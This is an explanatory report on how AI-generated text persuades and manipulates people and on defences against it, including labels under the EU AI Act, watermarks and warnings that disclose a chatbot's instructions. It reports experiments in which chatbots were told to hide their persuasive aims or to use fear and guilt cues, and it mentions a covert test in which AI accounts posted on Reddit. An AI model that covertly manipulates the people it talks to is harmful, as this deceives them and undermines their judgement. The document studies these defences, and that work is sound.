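# Defences against persuasive or manipulative AI-generated content

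## How AI-generated text persuades, and where a defence can act

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write text and hold conversations that change people's opinions and sometimes their actions. Political campaigns use them to exchange text messages with voters, covert influence operations use them to write posts, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, partly about politics. Defences against unwanted influence include labels on AI-generated text, warnings, training for readers, hidden marks that software can detect, limits built into the models, and separate AI systems that check those models. How effective each defence can be depends on how the influence works and which kinds of influence people want to stop.

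### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing them by deception, by concealment or by exploiting a weakness, so that the person cannot properly judge the influence. A charity's fundraising chatbot persuades if it explains what a donation pays for, with figures the donor can look up, but manipulates if the charity instructs it to make hesitant donors feel guilty. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses the guilt-tripping chatbot as a standard example of manipulation, because guilt-tripping targets the donor's emotions and bypasses deliberation.

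Philosophers have not agreed on a test that sorts every case this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, reviews the main candidates. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits subliminal advertising but misses nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which the target usually notices. A wider definition counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons, but it is too broad because it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview. Other definitions treat manipulation as trickery or as pressure, and each leaves out cases the other covers. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers most cases but doesn't explain what they have in common.

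A speaker can also mislead with accurate information by choosing which facts to include. Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who also uses body shaming. They use "persuasion" for both, as is common in this research, so a study "of persuasion" may well include manipulation.

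One large experiment suggests that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, even where it is clear, predicts less about whether people change their minds than one might expect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. One group talked to a version with a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and guilt. A second group talked to a version with the same kind of goal but an instruction not to deceive. A third only read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet on policy both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant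 difference between the two versions.

The pattern was less clear on other topics. In finance, the openly manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs people already held, and in health, only that version flipped beliefs more often than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues also found less belief change in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those that maligned an out-group, though these are correlations without a correction for the number of comparisons. Still, the results for political topics imply fairly directly that a defence that catches only manipulative cues will leave most of the influence in place.

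### AI against expert human persuaders

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, summarised experimental evidence that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content. In June, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert humans, a much harder test, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. The team, based mainly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, had published its plans before collecting the data.

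In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were randomly assigned a persuader and were not told whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for their research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's effect over the control conversation and the AI's lead over that group, both in points on the 100-point scale.

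| Human persuaders | Number | Effect over control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

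In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for that charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Giving away part of a £1 windfall is very different from committing to a monthly direct debit, and Linch (2026) thinks the paper overstates this finding for that reason in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought.

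The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations on policy, the AI's effect among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a new donation decision about four and a half months on, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. So a single conversation has a small lasting effect, and nobody yet knows the effect of repeated conversations.

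### A fast supply of apparent facts

The second experiment produced the most useful result for designing defences. It tried to narrow the gap between the AI and the human debaters from both sides. To improve the humans, it gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance.

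The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write it, while the AI had averaged 294 words with almost no delay. With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), so a gap of a point or so in either direction remains possible.

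The handicap mainly reduced the amount of information the AI provided. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

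This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't show exactly why. The handicap changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated. Each extra claim might persuade a little more, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular reader, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without considering the items at all. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters because only the last is plainly a weakness that a persuader can exploit.

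The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). At 37 claims in about 14 minutes, a new claim arrives roughly every 23 seconds, while the reader is also composing replies. The reader could in principle check the reasons offered but almost certainly won't, which puts this style of argument close to the disputed line between persuasion and manipulation even when nobody intends to deceive.

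### How much of this happens outside experiments

People who study AI persuasion disagree sharply about what these results mean for elections and public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever has the best systems could gain influence, as could the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took the study as a reason to make deliberate choices about the technology, because not choosing is also a choice. Earlier work points the same way. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which conversations with 19 models moved attitudes by around 10 points on average. In another experiment, during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, talking to a chatbot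 shifted candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do.

Simon is nevertheless among the doubters, arguing that the main obstacle is getting people's attention and that persuading them once they are listening is easier. Unlike voters, participants in experiments are paid to sit and read.

The 2026 American midterms were something close to a field test of this argument. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that a growing number of campaigns were using AI systems to hold text conversations with voters, sometimes to change their minds. Few voters replied, and one campaign heard back from only 1.7% of those it targeted, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). In a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, the group behind a chatbot supporting one candidate told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people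 and that over 10,000 had responded, a little under 1%. Even if every respondent had shifted by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift among everyone texted would have been about 0.12 points.

Tadepalli goes further and argues that superhuman persuasion should have shown up in the results. Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, which totalled at least $187 million, but polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. That inference is shaky, because an AI-generated advertisement differs from a 14-minute conversation and polls miss for many reasons. The point about influence operations is stronger, though somewhat dated. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five cases scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads.

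Other sceptics reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect AI persuasion to have less effect than people fear, because most people consume little political news and lasting change in public opinion is hard to produce at scale. They worry more that AI will let less capable actors produce content cheaply, and that governments will build their preferred narratives into the models. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships and capturing attention, and places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional. Linch gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments in this estimate, but also takes seriously a covert test on Reddit in which AI accounts did very well against human users.

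Both sides can be right about their own evidence. The low reply rates concern uninvited messages from campaigns. They are weak evidence about a chatbot that someone has opened to ask about a vaccine, a pension or a candidate, because the chatbot already has that person's attention and the conversation may resume tomorrow. Tadepalli deliberately leaves aside a related case, an AI that controls what a platform recommends. If AI persuasion turns out to matter a great deal, it is more likely to do so through systems and sources that people already consult, where low reply rates offer no protection.

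### Six places to intervene

Between the persuader's instructions and the reader's changed mind there are several points where a defence can act.

- The model that writes. Developers can train or instruct a model to refuse certain tasks, or to keep to accurate claims when it argues. This asks nothing of the reader, but it fails if the persuader can switch to a model without the limits.
- The marking of the text. Software can leave a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice, or attach a verifiable record of where the text came from. Detectors try to recognise AI writing without any such help. All of this concerns origin. A perfectly marked text can still be false.
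- The notice beside the text. It may state only that an AI wrote the words, or it may disclose what the AI has been instructed to make the reader believe. The second kind gives a reader much more to work with.
- The reader's own skill. Training can show people a weakened example of a manipulation technique so that they recognise it later. The near-zero correlation between false claims and suspicion suggests how little untrained readers detect by themselves.
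- A checking system. A second AI can follow the conversation and flag false claims or tactics as they appear; *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface of this sort. A machine can keep pace with 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, which a person can't.
- The choice of sources. People and AI systems both rely on pages, accounts and institutions they have reason to trust, and someone may have altered or taken over one of those. Careful reading of the final answer won't help much if the evidence underneath it is compromised.

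### How to tell whether a defence works

Researchers test a defence with the same basic method they use to measure persuasion. They randomly assign people to read a persuasive text with the defence, the same text without it, or an unrelated text. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a defence, such as a fact-checker, probably differ from those who don't. Each person answers the same question before and after reading, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and the difference is the attitude shift. The unrelated text shows how much answers drift without persuasion.

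The June study illustrates how to calculate a percentage reduction, although the researchers slowed the AI down to study the mechanism, not to protect anyone. The unrestricted AI shifted attitudes by about 13.8 points more than the control conversation did. With the limit on length and speed, the figure was about 9.6. Dividing the 4.2-point difference by the original 13.8 gives a reduction of about 30%.

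A percentage reduction in persuasion is hard to interpret without the size of the original shift. Halving a 2-point shift removes only 1 point, while cutting a 14-point shift by a third removes almost 5. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often use an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. For illustration, if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a reduction of 4.2 points would be a *d* of about 0.17.

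The choice of comparison group can also change the conclusion. Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome, such as a changed belief, in two groups. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same. Their comparison group read cards that argued for one side, so a ratio of 1 means that the AI did as well as the one-sided cards, not that it had no influence. In the health test, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing belief than people who read the cards.

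A defence against misleading text can also block accurate information. The limit on length and speed cut the number of claims, both true and false, and participants felt they had learned less. Any measure that simply makes people more suspicious of AI text would also weaken conversations in which a chatbot uses accurate evidence to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory. To detect this problem, researchers have to test the defence against an honest persuader as well as a misleading one. Suppose a warning reduces the effect of a false article from 10 points to 5, and the effect of an accurate article by the same amount. A test using only the false article would show that the warning halves the damage, but not that readers now discount good evidence as heavily as bad. The warning has therefore not improved discernment, the ability to tell reliable content from unreliable content.

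## The European labelling rules and what "AI-generated" labels do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has made it a legal duty to tell people that a chatbot or a text is AI. The duty has large exceptions, and it covers only a text's origin, not its accuracy or its publisher's aims. In many experiments, such labels made people trust a text less, but there is much less evidence that they stop the text from changing people's minds.

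### Who has to disclose what

Article 50 divides its duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop AI systems, or have them developed, and offer them under their own name. Deployers use AI systems in their work, as a newspaper does when it publishes articles drafted with a chatbot. Someone who uses AI for purely private purposes is not a deployer and has no duty to label anything.

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
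|---|---|---|---|
| A person interacts with an AI system | Provider | Design the system so that the person learns it is an AI | The fact is obvious; some police uses |
| A system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | Standard editing help; some police uses |
| A system reads people's emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | Some police uses |
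| An organisation uses AI to make a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Lighter disclosure for evident art, fiction or satire; some police uses |
| An organisation publishes AI text to inform the public on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Human review plus editorial responsibility; some police uses |

A deepfake here means an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. The notice must be easy to see and appear no later than the first contact, so a line in the terms of use doesn't count.

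The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, contain the most detailed interpretation of these duties. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and any financial or scientific development that people might debate. Without human review, a newspaper's AI summary of a town council decision needs a label, and so does an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page.

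Text counts as "published" only if it is open to a fairly large and indeterminate group of readers. A consultant's advice to one client doesn't count, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for the person who asked for it. This matters for persuasion because the largest attitude shifts in the experiments described earlier came from private conversations, where the only visible notice the law requires is that the chatbot is an AI. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the final guidelines go a little further for AI agents, systems that act on someone's behalf, which should also disclose whom they are acting for. A voter who hears from a campaign's agent would then know that it belongs to the campaign, but not what the campaign has instructed it to argue.

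### The exception for reviewed text

AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission says that the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which at a minimum means checking the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval or a review by another AI system is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The responsible person or organisation should also publish a name or function and contact details where readers can easily find them.

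The exception is sensible for accountability, because a newspaper that checks an AI draft and answers for its errors is in much the same position as one that checks a freelancer's draft. But it can also exempt a lot of persuasive content. A lobby group can publish a hundred one-sided AI-written articles without labels if a competent employee checks the facts in each and the group puts its name to them.

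A missing label therefore doesn't show that a human wrote the text. Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers either, although the Commission encourages them to keep labels attached. Covert influence operations also have a reason to ignore the rules, because they depend on readers not knowing who is behind their posts.

### Dates, fines and rules elsewhere

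The visible labels and the chatbot notice have been compulsory since 2 August 2026. Text that an AI wrote before that date needs a label if its publisher releases it afterwards and no exception applies. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain. No fine under Article 50 seems to have become public in the first four months. The visible work has been more practical. For example,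 Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, issued labels reading "AI created" and "AI modified" in Slovenian, which it describes in *A set of icons in the Slovenian language for labelling content*.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, put more of the burden on platforms. Providers must add visible labels to AI content that could confuse the public, including text, and hidden labels to the file data. Platforms must check for these labels and flag content they suspect is AI-generated. California's AI Transparency Act, which a 2025 amendment postponed to August 2026, covers images, video and audio from large providers, but not text. A Californian law from 2019 addresses manipulation more directly. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

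### The Code of Practice and its icon

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out what labels should look like, which Article 50 leaves open. Six independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The main benefit of signing is that compliance becomes easier to prove. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate in early July, so authorities will mostly check whether signatories follow it. They can still investigate signatories. Organisations that haven't signed have to show that their own methods work.

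One half of the Code covers machine-readable marks and the other covers labels for human readers. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises the labelling commitments. Signatories agree to use an icon or a written label, to place it where people will notice it at once under normal conditions, and to embed it in the content unless the platform's interface can display it. They also agree to keep policies for human review and to make sure someone holds editorial responsibility.

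The EU offers a free icon in three versions: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for content that AI has partly modified. Signatories may use an equivalent icon instead. In user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" accompanied it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Displaying the icon doesn't by itself prove that a publisher has complied.

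The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Code leaves unclear who is liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. It could be the company that made the generator, the platform that carries the file, or only the person who removed the marks. Visible labels on text are even easier to lose, because anyone can copy the words without the label.

### A test of labels on 1,601 Americans

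Even if everyone complies and the label stays on, it may not make a message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In June 2024 they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one message in favour of each of four American policy proposals, on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), importing medicines, paying college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. They corrected factual errors by hand. They chose topics on which few people hold firm views, so the messages had a good chance of persuading readers and any reduction caused by the label could be measured.

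The researchers measured how much each participant's attitude toward one proposal shifted on the usual 0–100 scale. Everyone assigned to a proposal read the same text. The researchers randomly told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

Support rose by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label shifted 0.11 points more than people who saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to +1.96) and 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label (−2.89 to +0.80). Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant differences in how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they were in their own view, or whether they intended to share the message.

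Participants had mostly believed what they were told. In the AI-label group 94.6% accepted that an AI was the author, and in the human-label group 89.3% accepted that a human was. (The paper's abstract gives 94.6% for the two groups together, but the number of people the researchers later excluded for disbelief, 86, fits the separate figures.)

The study could have missed a small effect. Compared with no label, which is the relevant comparison for a law that labels only AI text, the interval allows for a reduction of at most about 1.7 points, or 18% of the average shift. Compared with the human label, it allows for a reduction of nearly 30%. When the researchers dropped participants who hadn't believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who reject a label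 probably differ from people who accept it, and removing them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Older participants shifted 3.13 points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert. Party, education, prior knowledge and experience with AI made no such difference.

The design favours the AI in at least one way, because "Expert AI model" is a flattering description and the EU's icon contains nothing like it. The messages were also accurate and full of evidence, so the result may not apply to texts that rely on personal stories or on the author's honesty. Still, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a live-chat experiment in which the EU's label, without any claim of expertise, didn't reduce persuasion either.

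### Why other studies found a penalty

Many earlier studies did find that people rate text lower when it is labelled as AI-generated. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews several from journalism. In one, readers rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate even when the headlines were correct. In another, readers found labelled articles less trustworthy but still judged them accurate and fair. In a third, people were less willing to share labelled news, but only when it was political. Beyond news, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

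Most of this research did not measure persuasion, and a reader can think less of an article and still agree with it. The best evidence for this explanation comes from *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), in which a large, nationally representative sample of British adults read an article about a major policy proposal with or without an AI label. The label lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy but didn't change their support for the policy.

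That can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and found no penalty. Their wording may explain some of the difference. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on how social media credits AI use, Altay and Gilardi linked distrust of labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done the whole job. The word "expert" might counter that assumption. The EU's separate icon for partly modified content might do the same for publishers who can use it.

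The amount of text probably matters too. A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while a policy message contains reasons they can weigh for themselves. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that information about who wrote a message may have especially little effect when the writing is logical and fact-based. This would fit the finding, from the comparison with expert human persuaders, that AI persuades mainly by supplying many apparent facts. If readers are responding to those facts, a label about the author does not address the main source of influence.

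*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written content mainly when they believe it is mixed with human content. Each participant in the American study saw only one message. The penalty for labelled posts could be larger in a social media feed, where some posts carry labels and others don't.

No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so nobody can say how much each one contributes. The results are also mixed. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, cite work by Teigen and colleagues in which an AI label could reduce the impact of political arguments. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people a short story of about 200 words and found that the author label had no reliable effect on how creative, original or enjoyable they rated it. Current evidence suggests that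 labels have a small, possibly zero, effect on persuasion and a more common but uneven effect on trust.

### When a label lowers trust in accurate text

In the headline studies, "AI-generated" labels lowered trust in correct headlines as well as false ones. Lowering trust would be useful if it mainly affected false content, but by the test set out earlier, a label like this doesn't improve discernment.

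Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises an experiment in which participants judged claims illustrated with either AI-generated or human-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in the false claims beside them, as intended. But participants also started to judge whether a claim was true by where its image came from, so they became more willing to believe false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images.

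Labels can also warn about a post's potential harm rather than its AI origin. In research by Wittenberg and colleagues, which *Unspectacular Feed* also reviews, both kinds of label reduced belief in misleading posts. Origin labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts, and labels that mentioned harm were better suited to discouraging people from sharing misinformation. However, harm labels require someone to decide which posts are misleading before they spread. Origin labels don't require this judgement, so they are much easier to write into law.

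### The case for labels on other grounds

When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended it on the grounds that people have a right to know whether AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. This justification for the European rules doesn't depend on labels making AI less persuasive. The Commission's press release, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), also gives the more practical aim of reducing deception and manipulation.

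The right-to-know argument holds even if labels have no effect on attitudes. Concealment is one of the things that distinguish manipulation from persuasion. A voter who thinks they are messaging a local volunteer, but is really messaging a campaign's chatbot, has a false belief about what is influencing them. Had they known, they might have ended the conversation or asked different questions. A notice corrects that belief. If the voter reads on and still changes their mind, the influence is just as large but somewhat less manipulative. It may still be manipulative in other ways, for instance if the chatbot lies.

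Labels are also more useful for deepfakes and impersonation than for ordinary text, which makes the case for compulsory labels stronger for those kinds of content. Someone who learns that AI generated a video of a politician taking a bribe learns that the video is no evidence of a bribe. The same is true of a cloned voice that asks a relative for money. The quality of an argument about pensions, however, depends on its reasons and figures, not on who wrote it.

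The rules also make publishers more accountable, mostly through the exception. A publisher that wants to avoid the label has to check the facts and make a responsible person or organisation easy to find. This gives readers someone to complain to and regulators someone to fine. If authorities check that the reviews take place, the exception could improve AI-written news more than the label itself.

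Labels might also work by making people stop reading, since someone scrolling through a feed can skip anything with an AI icon. If getting attention is the main obstacle to persuasion, as Simon argues, losing even a modest share of readers could matter more than slightly changing the minds of those who stay. The evidence on whether labels reduce engagement is mixed. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to research in which engagement drops significantly once people know that AI made something. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work in which a label didn't significantly change self-reported engagement.

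Despite these benefits, labels could put honest publishers at a disadvantage. If disclosure reduces trust, publishers who label accurate text lose readers' confidence, while those who hide their use of AI keep it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme that contributed to the drafting of the Code, proposed a label that would also describe how a publisher had used AI and what safeguards it had applied. It warned that a plain label may lead people to assume unlabelled content is human-made. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, accepts that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but doubts that they can counter foreign interference or political division on their own.

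The American experiment gives a rough idea of how often people assumed a human author before labels became compulsory anywhere in Europe. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. If European readers come to expect a label on AI text, more of them could assume that unlabelled text is human, and so mistake reviewed or illegally unlabelled AI text for human writing.

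## Warnings about a chatbot's aims and about its flattery

A notice can go further than the European labels by telling people what a chatbot was set up to make them believe. In experiments published in August and September 2026, such warnings cut an AI's effect on political attitudes by roughly half. Warnings that a chatbot flatters its users have done much less. When researchers told people in advance that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, the AI still largely succeeded.

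### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, by Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, reports a live-chat experiment run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50's duty to announce a chatbot took effect. Each of 1,500 British adults rated a policy, chatted about it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers used 60 policies on which an AI had shifted opinion relatively easily in earlier British research. They instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. They presented the conversation to all participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

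One group of participants saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a sentence saying that their conversation partner was a chatbot, not a person. A third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. It stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this aim, and which position it would argue for. The card also quoted the instructions. Participants couldn't click past a card for the first ten seconds, and a short version stayed on screen during the chat. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it couldn't adjust its approach.

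| Notice | Attitude shift (points) | Participants who recalled the notice | Participants who openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | – | 7.1% |
| EU label | 13.1 | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| EU label and intent disclosure | 6.3 | 79.1% | 15.5% |

After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the intent disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3), an effect size of 0.25. The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies, but the method pulls each policy's estimate toward the overall average, which makes such agreement more likely.

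The label alone had no measurable effect. Because a non-significant difference can simply mean that a study was too small, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to treat any effect under 3.7 points as negligible, and then tested whether their data ruled out anything larger. The data did, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to +2.1 points. The label probably had no effect because it told participants nothing new. About 98% of participants who saw no notice knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of them wrongly recalled seeing a label.

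Telling people they are talking to an AI might even make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model argued against participants' opinions on questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many described its position as fixed, so people who thought they were talking to an AI may have seen little point in arguing. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which an AI was about equally persuasive whether people thought it was an AI or a human. The British experiment can't settle the question, because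 almost all of its participants knew they were talking to an AI.

### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out persuasion knowledge theory in 1994, in research on how consumers respond to advertising. People learn how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognise an attempt, they use that knowledge to look for the tactic, think about what the speaker has left out and decide how much to be moved. They may take "Most of your neighbours have already signed" as news from a friend but recognise it as a sales technique from a canvasser. According to the theory, a disclosure should help only if people don't already know about the intent, which would explain why a label saying only that content is AI-generated fails and a disclosure of intent works.

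This kind of resistance can be rational. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about a policy, ten on each side, and a chatbot presents five, all in favour. If it picked facts at random, this would happen about 1.6% of the time, compared with about 28% if 16 of the 20 facts favoured the policy. Five favourable facts from an impartial source are therefore about 17 times more likely when the case for the policy is that strong, and readers should become more confident in it. A chatbot instructed to support the policy would present five favourable facts either way, so their one-sidedness is no evidence of the overall balance. Each fact may still be true, new and worth knowing, which may partly explain why people who had read the chatbot's instructions still moved by 6.3 points.

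Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's other measures mostly fit the theory. Compared with participants who saw only the label, those who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot had tried to influence them (by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale), considered it more manipulative (0.62 on the same scale) and reported more counterarguing, such as looking for flaws or thinking of contrary information (0.49). They also rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100. But they weren't significantly angrier, and anger was low in every group, which makes it less likely that people resisted simply because they resented the attempt to influence them.

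The participants' messages provide some evidence that doesn't depend on self-reports. About twice as many people in the intent-disclosure group as in the others used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced". People in the intent-disclosure group also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 against 3.0), so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded.

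None of this proves that awareness caused the resistance. The researchers asked about counterarguing after measuring attitudes, so people who hadn't changed their minds may have inferred that they had been counterarguing. Even people who saw no notice scored about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness of persuasion, above the midpoint, so many of them already suspected that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. People who saw the card may have reacted to the chatbot's aim, its side, its method or its instruction to conceal the aim, and the experiment can't separate these. If they reacted to the concealment, a campaign with nothing to hide could disclose its aims and lose less of its persuasive effect.

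### A general warning

The intent disclosure requires someone to know and reveal a particular chatbot's instructions. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that doesn't require this knowledge. In a few sentences, the warning explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make unintentional mistakes, and that someone can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate, for instance by emphasising one side of an issue.

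They tested it on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing and zoning with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which relied on either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each participant's starting position, or took a randomly chosen side if the participant had started near the middle. Some participants in the second experiment also saw a more specific warning, which added that the AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the question under discussion.

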